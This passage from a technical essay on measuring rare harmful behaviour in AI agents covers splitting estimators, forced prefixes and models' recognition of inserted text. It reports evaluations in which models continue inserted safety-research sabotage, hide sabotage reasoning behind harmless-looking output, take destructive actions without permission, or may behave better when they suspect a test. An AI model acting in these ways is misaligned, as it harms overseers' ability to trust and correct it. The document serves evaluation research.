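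(1 + (1−p1)/(n1·p1)) × … × (1 + (1−pk)/(nk·pk)) − 1.

When the terms are small, this is close to their sum, which is the formula used in the earlier comparison of different numbers of stages. With 2,000 starts per stage, the squared relative error in the credential example is 1.0245 × 1.0095 × 1.0495 − 1 = 0.085, so the relative error is about 29%. More than half of the squared error comes from the third stage, where the evaluator expects only 20 successes. Direct sampling would need about 1.2 million full runs to be equally precise, compared with 6,000 starts here.

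### Prefixes that share an ancestor

The 2,000 continuations at stage 2 come from only 40 runs, and agents' prefixes differ. Suppose half of the ways of finding the credential lead to its use 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but if 25 of the 40 saved prefixes happen to be of the dangerous kind, the second fraction will be around 6.25%, however many continuations the evaluator runs.

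The extra relative variance is v/(n1·p1), where n1·p1 is the expected number of saved prefixes and v is the variance of the continuation probability across prefixes divided by the square of its average. In this example, v = 0.05²/0.05² = 1, so the relative variance rises by 1/40, from 0.085 to about 0.11, and the relative error rises from 29% to 33%.

The error is much larger in the earlier version of the example, where 90% of the prefixes lead to use of the credential 1% of the time and the other 10%, the searching prefixes, do so 41% of the time. In that version v is 5.76 and the relative error is about 49%. The saved set contains only about four searching prefixes, which produce most of the runs that reach the next stage. There is a 1.5% chance that it contains none. The estimate would then be around 0.000002, a fifth of the true value, and nothing in the later stages would look wrong.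 In one 2024 test of splitting, a stage gave a misleading result because it started from seven surviving runs.

The table gives the relative error of the whole estimate for different numbers of starts, assuming the third-stage probability is 1% from every prefix.

| Starts at stages 1, 2 and 3 | 5% from every prefix | Half 10%, half 0% | 90% at 1%, 10% at 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 29% | 33% | 49% |
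| 2,000 / 200,000 / 200,000 | 16% | 22% | 41% |
| 20,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 25% | 25% | 28% |

In the last column, 396,000 additional continuations reduce the error from 49% to only 41%, because they all come from the same 40 prefixes. Another 18,000 starts from the prompt bring it down to 28%. Cérou and Guyader similarly note that when runs are copied too often, most of the computing time goes to highly correlated trajectories.

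The evaluator can tell from her data how much the prefixes differ. Suppose she continues each of the 40 prefixes exactly 50 times and counts the successes for each. If every prefix had a 5% chance of success, the counts would average 2.5 with a variance of about 2.4. If half had a 10% chance and the other half had none, the average would be the same, but the variance would be about 8.5. Using each prefix equally often also gives an unbiased estimate, and a slightly more precise one than drawing prefixes at random.

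### Dividing the budget

The squared relative error is close to the sum of Vi/ni over all stages. Vi is (1−pi)/pi plus an allowance for how much the prefixes saved at stage i differ in their chances of leading to harm. If each start at stage i uses ci of a fixed budget, the error is smallest when ni is proportional to √(Vi/ci).

In the example with the 1% and 41% prefixes, V is 337 at stage 1, 19 at stage 2 and 99 at stage 3. If every start takes the same amount of compute, the best division of 6,000 starts is about 3,370, 800 and 1,830, which reduces the relative error from 49% with an equal division to 43%. Stage 1 needs the most starts even though another stage has a lower probability. If the prefixes didn't differ, the best division would be about 1,970, 1,230 and 2,800, and it would be only slightly better than an equal one.

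Stage-1 runs are usually the longest because they start from the prompt, but their number should fall only with the square root of the compute each one takes. If each takes four times as much compute as a continuation, the evaluator should halve their number relative to the other stages. Until she has measured the variation between prefixes in the pilot, it seems safer to start too many stage-1 runs than too few, because later continuations can't make up for prefixes she never collected.

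### Intervals

The formula for independent continuations gives an interval that is too narrow when prefixes differ. The most reliable alternative is to repeat the whole procedure, starting new runs from the prompt each time, and calculate the interval from the spread of the products. The standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of repetitions.

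This needn't take more starts, since the evaluator can run ten procedures with 200 starts per stage instead of one with 2,000. If the prefixes are alike, the relative error of the average is about 32%, compared with 29% for the single large procedure. But each small procedure saves only about four prefixes at stage 1 and has a 15% chance of producing no leak. She has to include these zeros in the average, because leaving them out would raise it by about 18%.

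Ten products are a small sample from a skewed distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* gives an extreme example, in which a simulated particle can reach its target through either of two channels. With one choice of score, the average over six million repetitions was 1.3 in 10 billion. Without the 100 highest estimates, it was a tenth of that. An evaluator who repeated this simulation ten times would almost certainly get an estimate far too low, with a narrow interval. The probability was much smaller than in the credential example, but an agent with a common safe-looking route and a rare dangerous one could lead to the same kind of underestimate. The paper suggests comparing the results from different scores. If their intervals don't overlap, there are too few repetitions.

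If the evaluator can run only one large procedure, she can resample the 2,000 runs that started from the prompt, since every continuation descends from one of them. She draws 2,000 of these runs at random, with replacement. Each time a run is drawn, she includes all its descendants, whether they succeeded or failed at later stages. She then recomputes the three fractions and their product. She repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the products as the interval. Resampling individual continuations would again make the interval too narrow, because it would treat continuations from the same prefix as independent.

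This method needs leaks that descend from enough different original runs. If 18 of the 20 leaks descend from two of the original runs, the interval is based mostly on two observations, so the evaluator should report the number of distinct first ancestors with the result. Resampling also can't account for a kind of prefix that never appeared. If 1% of the runs that find the credential do so in an especially dangerous way, a set of 40 prefixes has a 67% chance of including no prefix from those runs.

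### Stages with no successes

Suppose the evaluator tests another agent and gets 40 successes at the first stage, 100 at the second and none at the third. The product of the three estimates is zero, though the agent may still be able to leak data. If the prefixes are all alike, the 2,000 failures at the third stage put a 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.0015, on the last factor. Multiplying this by the estimates for the first two stages, 0.02 and 0.05, gives a bound of 1.5 in a million on the whole probability.

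That treats the first two fractions as exact. To allow for their errors, she can take a 98.3% upper bound on each of the three factors, so that the chance of any bound being too low is at most 5%. The bounds are about 0.028, 0.062 and 0.002, and their product is about 3.5 in a million.

This calculation assumes that the prefixes are alike, and the 4,000 continuations improve the bound only if the prefixes she saved are similar enough to those she might have saved. Suppose instead that a few ways of finding the credential always lead to a leak and the others never do. Seeing no leak from 40 prefixes would still allow the dangerous kind to make up as much as 7% of all prefixes, at the 95% confidence level. The probability of a leak could then be as high as 0.02 × 0.07 = 0.0014, which is almost the same as the bound of 3/2,000 = 0.0015 that the 2,000 original runs would give alone.

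She can also keep running the empty stage until it has produced a set number of successes, say ten. If that takes n continuations, 9/(n−1) is an unbiased estimate of the factor. This takes longer when the next event is rarer, and would never end if the event never happened, so she needs a limit on n. It may be better to divide the stage in two, as she would after a pilot run, and measure both parts on new runs.

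Zeros also make it hard to compare estimation methods. Parulekar and Liu point out that searches for rare inputs often find none for the rarest outputs and so return an estimate of exactly zero. The usual error measures use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the estimate, and both are undefined at zero. They propose a measure that stays finite there and lets the user choose how much more heavily to weight underestimates than overestimates. Which method ranks first depends on that choice. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their splitting method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the alternative could score better because it tends to overestimate.

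## Forcing a partial run the agent did not write

Splitting can't get past a stage that no run reaches, because there is no prefix to restart from. Suppose the evaluator gives the credential task to a more cautious agent and runs it 20,000 times from the prompt. The agent finds the password in about 400 runs but never uses it. More continuations from those 400 prefixes might eventually produce a login, but she may run out of budget first. She can still find out what the agent would do after a login by writing the login herself.

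She takes one of the saved prefixes, adds some reasoning and a login command in the agent's format, and runs that command on the restored machine so that the environment matches the text. Then she starts the agent from there, as though it had written the whole prefix. A *forced prefix* can be an edited version of the agent's own run, as here, or written entirely by a person or another model.

### What a forced prefix measures

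Let x be a prefix that ends at the moment a run reaches the login stage. Write r(x) for the probability that the agent, left to itself, produces exactly x, and q(x) for the probability that it goes on from x to send data out. If every leak passes through this stage, then

P(leak) = Σ r(x)·q(x) = R × q̄.

The sum is over all prefixes at which a run can enter the stage. R is the stage's reach probability, and q̄ is the average of q(x), weighted by how often the agent produces each prefix.

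Suppose 20 of 200 continuations from the forced prefix x send data out. The evaluator can then estimate q(x) as 0.10 for that one prefix. She has learned nothing about R, because she put the agent at the stage herself. The 0.10 is a fair estimate of q̄ only if her prefix is typical of the ones the agent would write.

She has to estimate R from runs that start at the prompt. None of her 20,000 runs included a login, so the 95% upper bound on R is 3/20,000, or 0.00015. If 10% is the right continuation probability, the chance of a leak is at most 0.000015. If she would rather not assume that, she can use q̄ ≤ 1, but then the bound stays at 0.00015 and the forced continuations haven't improved it.

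Comparing two agents by continuation rate alone can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose agent A leaks data in 10% of continuations from a forced login, and agent B in 1%. If A makes such a login on its own in one run in a million and B in one run in a thousand, and the forced prefix is typical for both, then A leaks data in one run in 10 million and B in one in 100,000. B is therefore 100 times as likely to leak data, despite its lower continuation rate.

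An evaluator can estimate the whole probability from forced starts if the prefixes come from a source that produces each prefix x with a known probability g(x). Each harmful continuation then counts as r(x)/g(x), its *importance weight*, instead of 1, where r(x) is the probability that the agent would write x itself. If the source writes a prefix once in 100 tries and the agent would write it once in a million, a harmful continuation from it counts as 0.0001.

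Angell and colleagues use a version of this for single replies. They alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe. In one of their settings, the altered model writes the first tokens of a reply and the original model finishes it. Given those tokens, the rest of the reply has the same probability whichever model wrote them, so only the first tokens affect the weight. By choosing among settings like this one, they matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

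The source must also write the kinds of prefix that the agent would write on the way to the harm. Yang and colleagues warn that if it rarely does, a few samples get very large weights, and the estimate can collapse even though the altered model produces plenty of harmful outcomes. An evaluator who writes one prefix by hand has no g(x), but she can check how probable her text is under the agent.

### Scoring a fixed sequence token by token

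A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, including one that somebody else has chosen. The evaluator can therefore feed in a complete written run and multiply the probabilities of the tokens the agent would have had to write. She leaves out the tokens of the tool outputs, since the environment writes those. The product is the probability of the agent's part given those outputs. If the tools could have returned something else, she also needs the probability of the outputs. She should use the sampling settings the agent normally runs with, because some settings never sample unlikely tokens, and a single such token then makes the whole run impossible. She also needs access to the model's probabilities for text she supplies, which many commercial services don't offer.

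Researchers at Google DeepMind have scored human-written task solutions this way. One pass through the model can measure a probability of one in a trillion with no sampling error. But this is the probability of one path, and an agent can usually do the same harm by many paths, so it's only a lower bound on the probability of the harm.

A small example shows how much it can leave out. Suppose the agent has just read the password, can reason in only two ways, and can log in with only three commands. The last four columns give the probability of each action after each way of reasoning.

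| Reasoning | Probability of this reasoning | Remote shell | Database client | Short script | Any login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The test needs the database, so I'll log in." | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| "Nobody gave me this password, so I'll ask." | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The evaluator writes the first line of reasoning followed by the remote shell command, and scores it at 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The true probability that the next action is a login is a sum over all the reasoning and all the login commands:

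P(login | x) = Σ P(reasoning | x) × Σ P(command | x, reasoning).

Here that is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.049, more than twice her score.

With real text the gap is far larger. An agent can write one command with its options in a different order, use a different program for the same purpose, or phrase the same thought in many ways. If a piece of reasoning is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the exact text has a probability of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. A path that includes it will score below one in a billion even if the agent logs in 5% of the time. Adding a harmless sentence to the reasoning lowers the score further without changing the danger.

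Scoring the login command straight after the password, with no reasoning in between, would avoid this, but it measures how likely the agent is to log in when it skips its reasoning, which it almost never does. Suppose that probability is 0.30. An evaluator who reports 0.30 as a lower bound overestimates the real figure of 0.049 about sixfold. A valid lower bound would be 0.30 multiplied by the tiny probability that the agent skips its reasoning.

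### Sampling the next action instead

The alternative is to sample the agent's next step, including its reasoning, many times from the same prefix and have a judge or a program decide whether each action is a login. In the example, 2,000 samples would contain about 98 logins, giving a relative error of about 10%. The evaluator doesn't need to list the commands in advance, because sampling draws every wording and route in proportion to its probability. Like direct sampling, this method needs far too many samples when the action is very rare.

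She can also combine the two by sampling only the reasoning and then scoring a list of login commands after each sample. With 2,000 samples of reasoning, this reduces the relative error in the example to about 5%, but it misses any login command that isn't on her list. Scoring alone works well when the output has few possible forms, such as yes or no, or a tool name from a short menu. It can also help her check a forced prefix, since a token with a very low probability may mark the place where the agent would have done something else, although sometimes it's just an unusual word.

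Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test that samples the next action from real transcripts. Anthropic took internal sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session just before that action, had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each write one new action, and used a judge model to decide whether each new action was destructive. The sessions came from both models, so each model continued some of its own sessions and some of the other model's.

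Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the prefixes. All the rates were below 50%, even though every original session had gone on to a destructive action.

Rates like these are useful for comparing models, but they would be too high as continuation probabilities for a stage, because Anthropic chose the sessions by how they ended. In the running example, an evaluator who restarted only from runs where the agent went on to use the credential would measure a continuation probability of about 34% instead of 5%, because in most of those runs the agent was searching for a credential.

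### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage evaluation

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used both ordinary runs and forced prefixes to study whether a model doing research inside an AI company would sabotage work on AI safety. Such sabotage could leave later models less safe without anyone noticing. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release snapshots of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

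The evaluation has 297 scenarios. In each one, the model acts as a research agent inside a frontier AI company and works through a whole task without human help. The scenarios differ in the research's purpose, its method, and whether it threatens the tested model's continued operation.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the scenarios for an earlier version. They might combine a purpose, such as reducing self-preservation in a model, with an activity, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor for the company's traffic, and then decide whether the model to be changed is the one they are testing. Every scenario gives the tested model chances to do the job badly in ways that would leave the model being changed less altered, or closer to the tested model's own values.

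That earlier version ran on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the user and the tools for the model being tested. The simulating model could roll a conversation back and try again, often because the tested model had refused or mentioned being tested. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last branch, for any branch, and averaged over branches. An evaluator can't estimate a reach probability from the last branch, because the simulating model has steered it.

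In the full paper of the same title, Kirk, Souly and colleagues again build on Petri, but their new evaluation runs the models inside Claude Code. In the first half of the evaluation, the models did their tasks, grader models read the transcripts, and people reviewed what the graders flagged. UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models and attributed every flag to a grader's mistake. The case study had also found none by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release Opus 4.5. Splitting can't be used without a run that begins sabotage.

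In the second half, a separate model generated realistic trajectories in which an agent reasons about sabotage and starts to carry it out. UK AISI cut these off at various points and gave each one to the tested model as if it were that model's own task history. UK AISI then assessed whether the tested model exposed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | Sabotage in ordinary runs | Actively continued forced sabotage | Continuations in which reasoning and output disagreed |
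|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | none | 0% | no continuations |

The last column counts cases in which the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. UK AISI measured this only where the forced history already contained such reasoning, and it doesn't know why Mythos Preview's figure is so much higher. A judge given only a model's reports to the user could miss most of these cases, and the measured continuation rate would then be too low.

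The continuation percentages also depend on what the evaluator counts as harm. A model that left the earlier sabotage in place without adding to it could still hand over damaged research. An evaluator who cares about damaged research, no matter who caused the damage, should count those runs too.

Anthropic reports that external testers, whom it doesn't name, got matching results. It also reports that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. The same forced prefixes can therefore give noticeably different rates for two versions of one model, so an estimate from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

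Kirk and colleagues also measured "prefill awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it didn't write the earlier part of a trajectory, and found it low in all four models. However, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, disowned 88% of inserted misaligned trajectories.

Suspecting a test is different from noticing an insertion. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of the ordinary runs but only 2.2% of the forced ones. The figures were 16% and 3.9% for Sonnet 4.6, and 0% and 0.5% for Opus 4.6. These low rates are only mildly reassuring, because UK AISI found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. Kirk and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 brought up testing unprompted notably often, so its 0% may be partly because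 it behaves better when it suspects a test.

### What such figures would bound

UK AISI calls the continuation results less direct evidence than the ordinary runs, because these contexts may never arise in a model's real work. Anthropic similarly calls them "not a direct proxy for deployment behaviour". An evaluator needs to combine the continuation results with the ordinary runs to bound the risk.

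Take a hypothetical 1,000 ordinary runs of Mythos Preview in which it never begins any sabotage. The 95% upper bound on the probability of beginning is 3/1,000. Multiplying by the continuation rate gives

0.003 × 0.07 = 0.00021,

or about 2 in 10,000 tasks. At 10,000 such tasks a day, this would still allow two cases of continued sabotage every day.

The calculation treats 7% as exact. If it came from 7 of 100 continuations, which is also a hypothetical figure, an upper bound that allows for the error in both factors would be about 5 in 10,000. Even if none of the 100 continuations had been harmful, the true rate could still be 3%, the rate UK AISI measured for Opus 4.6. If the graders caught only half of the runs in which sabotage began, the upper bound on the probability that sabotage begins would double to 6 in 1,000.

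A bigger assumption is that the forced prefixes resemble the ones Mythos Preview would write if it began sabotage on its own. They may not, because a model that starts sabotage unprompted has presumably written reasoning that led it there, and that reasoning is still in its context at the next step. Another model's text may not have the same effect. If Mythos Preview continued its own sabotage 70% of the time, the bound from the same 1,000 runs would be 2 in 1,000, ten times higher. The ordinary runs alone, with no assumption about continuation, give a bound of 3 in 1,000.

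The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the 297 scenarios. Anthropic points out in its system card that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only where it is highly confident that nobody would detect it. A thousand runs in recognisable test scenarios can't put a useful limit on the probability of either kind of sabotage.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, in UK testing, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. If that ratio compares how often the models continue a compromise already under way, the overall risk from Mythos 5 is about seven times as high only if it is as likely as the older versions to begin one.

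A forced prefix is close to what the agent would meet in real use in one situation, when the agent inherits a trajectory that another model started. UK AISI gives the example of a research environment with several models. To estimate the probability of sabotage there, the evaluator would also need to measure how often the first model begins sabotage and passes the task on. If that happened in one task in 10,000, and Mythos Preview continued such work 7% of the time, both models would take part in sabotage in about 7 tasks in a million.

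## Partial runs the agent would never reach by itself

An agent that works alone doesn't inherit a trajectory from another model. For such an agent, a forced prefix can only stand in for the prefixes that the agent would write itself. The factor that belongs in the product is still q̄, the chance of harm q(x) averaged over the agent's own arrivals at the stage. Let w(x) be the share of those arrivals that are at the prefix x, and g(x) the share that x makes up of the prefixes the evaluator writes. Her continuations measure Σ g(x)·q(x) instead of q̄, so the error is

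Σ (g(x) − w(x))·q(x).

This is zero if she writes each prefix as often as the agent produces it, or if harm is equally likely to follow each one. Otherwise, it is zero only by coincidence.

Suppose 90% of the agent's own prefixes at the login stage lead to a leak with probability 0.001, and the other 10% with probability 0.05. The true factor is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. If the evaluator writes one prefix herself and the agent leaks data from it 20% of the time, her estimate of the factor is about 34 times too high. If the agent reaches the stage with probability R = 0.001, she reports 200 leaks per million runs when the true figure is 5.9. Sampling more continuations from her prefix will only make the 20% estimate more precise. If the agent recognises that it didn't write the prefix and abandons the task, she gets a factor of zero. Even a perfect copy of the agent's most common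 kind of prefix gives 0.001, about a sixth of the true value.

If the agent has zero probability of reaching a partial run, the product is zero, whatever the agent does from there. For example, an evaluator might write a partial run in which the agent logs in with a tool that its software doesn't offer. Even if the agent then leaks data every time, the partial run contributes 0 × 1 = 0 to the agent's own leak rate.

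An exact text can also have zero probability for an unimportant reason, such as one token that the agent's sampling settings exclude, even though the agent often reaches the same situation with different wording. The evaluator needs to know how often the agent reaches prefixes from which it would behave the same way, and she can't learn that from the probability of her exact wording.

### Foreign wording and foreign situations

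Suppose the agent sometimes logs in with a password it has found, usually after a brief remark that the test needs the database. If the evaluator writes two paragraphs of careful reasoning before the same command, only the wording is unusual for the agent, so she can fix the partial run by rewording it. If she writes that the agent has decided to take revenge on the company, she describes a situation the agent wouldn't create. Rewording won't make that situation more likely, so she has to force a different point in the run or drop the claim about how often the agent causes harm by itself.

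Wording that a model would not have produced itself can be enough to change what the model does next. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Models trained as assistants had three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. When five open models each read all five models' replies to the same 20 prompts, every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The effect was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

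Higher entropy could make a rare action much more likely. As a hypothetical illustration, if foreign text flattened a choice between two actions as much as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.2 would, an action with a probability of 0.001 would rise to about 0.003. G. and Lindsey studied chat replies, and their results don't show whether harmful actions in particular become more likely.

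In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in two scenarios, one in which the models sometimes blackmail a colleague and one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from a different run of the same model had little effect on the outcome. They also sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

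The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, foreign sentences had no visible effect there in 25% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for the model's own sentences. Macar and colleagues observed that models often ignored the foreign sentences or soon wrote over them.

An evaluator who inserts a sentence of doubt into the credential agent's reasoning might therefore wrongly conclude that doubt wouldn't stop the agent. But these sentences were all meant to deter harm, so it's less clear that a model would as readily ignore an inserted sentence favoring use of the login.

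### Whether models recognise inserted text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues based their main test on everyday preferences, such as whether a model prefers a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, because a model that rejects an inserted plan to steal data may object to theft without noticing that the plan was inserted. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept a question for that model only if it chose the same option every time. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

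They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's preference, in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** a few sentences of deliberation that stop in mid-sentence.
- **Direct answer:** the first 25 words or so of the reply, also cut off in mid-sentence.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete previous reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

*Detection* means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text wasn't its own. *Resistance* means that its final position differs from the inserted one, whether or not it noticed the insertion. The table gives Opus 4.5's results for inserted text that argued against its preference.

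| Place of insertion | Detected when asked | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted, but did not detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text that it had really written. Across the eight models tested, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated.

These detection rates are low partly because the question required an immediate answer without reasoning. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. It was less accurate when the question didn't mention tampering. When the system prompt warned it that somebody might have inserted text, both detection and resistance rose, but it also departed from its own earlier answers more often.

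The figures for inserted reasoning should be treated with some caution. When a commercial model didn't accept text in its hidden reasoning, the researchers put the text in a visible reasoning block in the reply. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected these insertions, it cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, nearly always the visible block. For inserted direct answers, it most often cited a voice unlike its own.

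When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, with no clear change in resistance. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold, while the odds of detection less than doubled. An evaluator who imitates the agent's style may therefore avoid detection without making the agent more likely to go along with the prefix.

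The same pattern appeared on 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its accuracy at detecting the insertion fell almost to chance. When it objected, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. Resistance to a forced prefix may therefore reflect the agent's values rather than recognition that the text was inserted. If the agent would also turn back after writing the same reasoning itself, then turning back belongs in the estimate of its true probability of continuing.

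### Disowned misconduct and misleading clues

The earlier figure, that Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of misaligned trajectories, comes from a separate test with 500 synthetic transcripts of agents that steal model weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. Wang and colleagues cut each transcript off shortly before a late harmful step, had the tested model write one continuation, and then asked it whether the earlier messages were its own.

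The 88% figure has no control. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had committed such serious misconduct by itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own. If it never disowned its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on foreign and on genuine text) would be 94%. If it also disowned its own misconduct 88% of the time, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. The second case is plausible, because Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of the successful coding runs it had written itself.

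In the same test, about 94% of GPT-5.2's continuations didn't carry the misconduct further, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Wang and colleagues list four possible reasons for such improvement: a stronger tendency to return to good behavior, better understanding that the earlier actions were wrong, recognition of inserted text, and recognition of a test. Only the first two would apply to a run the agent had begun itself.

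On harmless transcripts, models relied on clues that had little to do with authorship. When the test software reloaded saved runs, it added hidden tags to messages GPT-5.2 had written. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of insertion. Removing them shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on coding runs.

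Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, claimed to remember "the whole thinking process" when shown a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of transcript. With one version of the question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% on coding runs, but close to 50% on chats and on simulated agent tasks. GPT-5.2 was below chance on the coding runs and above 70% on the other two. Africa, Souly and colleagues likewise call the ability inconsistent and shallow in an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*. A figure from other transcripts may be far too high or far too low, so the evaluator has to measure the ability on her own transcripts.

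Models also seldom mention an insertion unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in each of 198 ordinary conversations with text from other sources, and tested 14 models. The best detector, Opus 4.6, rated a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When the researchers only told the models to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. An agent's failure to mention a forced prefix is therefore poor evidence that it mistook the prefix for its own writing.

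Recognising an inserted prefix matters for the estimate only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent leaks data in 2% of forced continuations and, when asked, says it didn't write 88% of the prefixes. If it never leaks after recognising an insertion, all the leaks come from the other 12% of prefixes, and its leak rate on those is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. If recognition makes no difference, the rate is 2% for both groups. Opus 4.5 often detected an inserted answer and went along with it anyway, so the evaluator shouldn't automatically assume the higher figure.

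An evaluator can ask the agent whether it wrote each prefix, then compare the leak rates for the prefixes it says it wrote and those it says it didn't. She should ask in a separate copy of the run, so that the question can't affect the continuation. A difference wouldn't prove that the agent's recognition of a prefix as not its own changed the leak rate, because those prefixes may also contain worse behavior.

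### Having the agent write the prefix

The best repair is to let the agent write the step itself. The evaluator goes back to one of the agent's own prefixes, just before the login she wanted to force, and samples the next step 5,000 times. If four samples contain a login, she has four prefixes in the agent's own words and an estimated login probability of about 0.0008 from that point. She no longer needs to force the login, and the method is now splitting with extra samples at one point. If no sample contains a login, the 95% upper bound from that prefix is 3/5,000, or 0.0006, and she has some evidence that the situation, and not just her wording, is unlikely for the agent. To get a fair average over the stage, she has to repeat this from many of the agent's prefixes.

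When the step is too rare for this, she can instruct the agent to write it and then delete the instruction. The agent may still detect that the text was inserted. In the main preference test, Opus 4.5 detected up to 35% of the inserted passages, though it had written them itself on instruction. When Wang and colleagues gave it five of its ordinary answers to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for direct answers, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance also fell, but by less. Having another model imitate the style seems less reliable. In the test with replaced replies, paraphrased and imitated text made several models slightly more suspicious than plain foreign text did.

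A deleted instruction can also still influence the agent through the text it helped produce. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They then removed the hint and pasted after each question increasingly long portions of reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of this reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. Similarly, the instruction "log in with any password you find" could influence a continuation even after the evaluator removed it. Rewriting under instruction makes the wording familiar, but leaves the reach probability unknown and may raise the continuation rate.

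She should normally have the agent rewrite only its reasoning and messages, and leave the commands and their outputs unchanged. If she changes a command, she has to run the new version.

### Format, and an earlier starting point

A partial run should copy the agent's format from the raw request to the model, since a transcript viewer may not show everything the model receives. The reasoning should be as long as the agent's usually is and, if the service allows it, appear in the same field. Tool calls should follow the agent's conventions, including how it names files and handles errors.

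As a simple control, the evaluator can save some of the agent's own runs, reload them through the same software, and ask the agent whether it wrote them. If it often denies writing them, then either the software is leaving traces or the agent denies writing text for some other reason, and its answers about the forced prefixes are weak evidence. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can also compare the average log-probability of her text with that of the agent's own text at similar points in a run. A much lower average suggests that her wording is unlike the agent's. A normal average doesn't show that the situation is typical, because a few decisive tokens can be very unlikely in an otherwise ordinary text.

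The situation is less foreign to the agent if the evaluator ends the prefix at an earlier, more ordinary point. For example, she can end it just after the agent has opened the file with the password, rather than writing the decision to log in. The agent then makes that decision itself, and she uses its continuations to estimate the chance that it both logs in and leaks data. This chance is smaller, so she needs more continuations to estimate it, but she has invented much less of the run.

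*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses similarly modest prefixes to measure skill. It starts models that have had no assistant training from the first few steps of another model's run, such as looking at the files in a repository. The researchers check that these steps don't give away the solution. They also vary the prefix's length and the run it comes from, and an evaluator of harmful behavior can do the same. If the leak rate stays near zero until she includes the last two sentences of the reasoning she wrote, those sentences are causing the leaks.

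Ordinary situations can also come from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes conversations from a recent deployment, keeps the opening fixed, and has a model that is about to be released write the next reply. The situations are realistic, though an older model wrote the earlier assistant turns. OpenAI also used five of its models to regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 publicly shared chats, and compared the failure rates with those in current private traffic. The choice of conversations matters because people who share their chats may use a model differently, and for less sensitive matters.

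### Comparing forced and resampled prefixes

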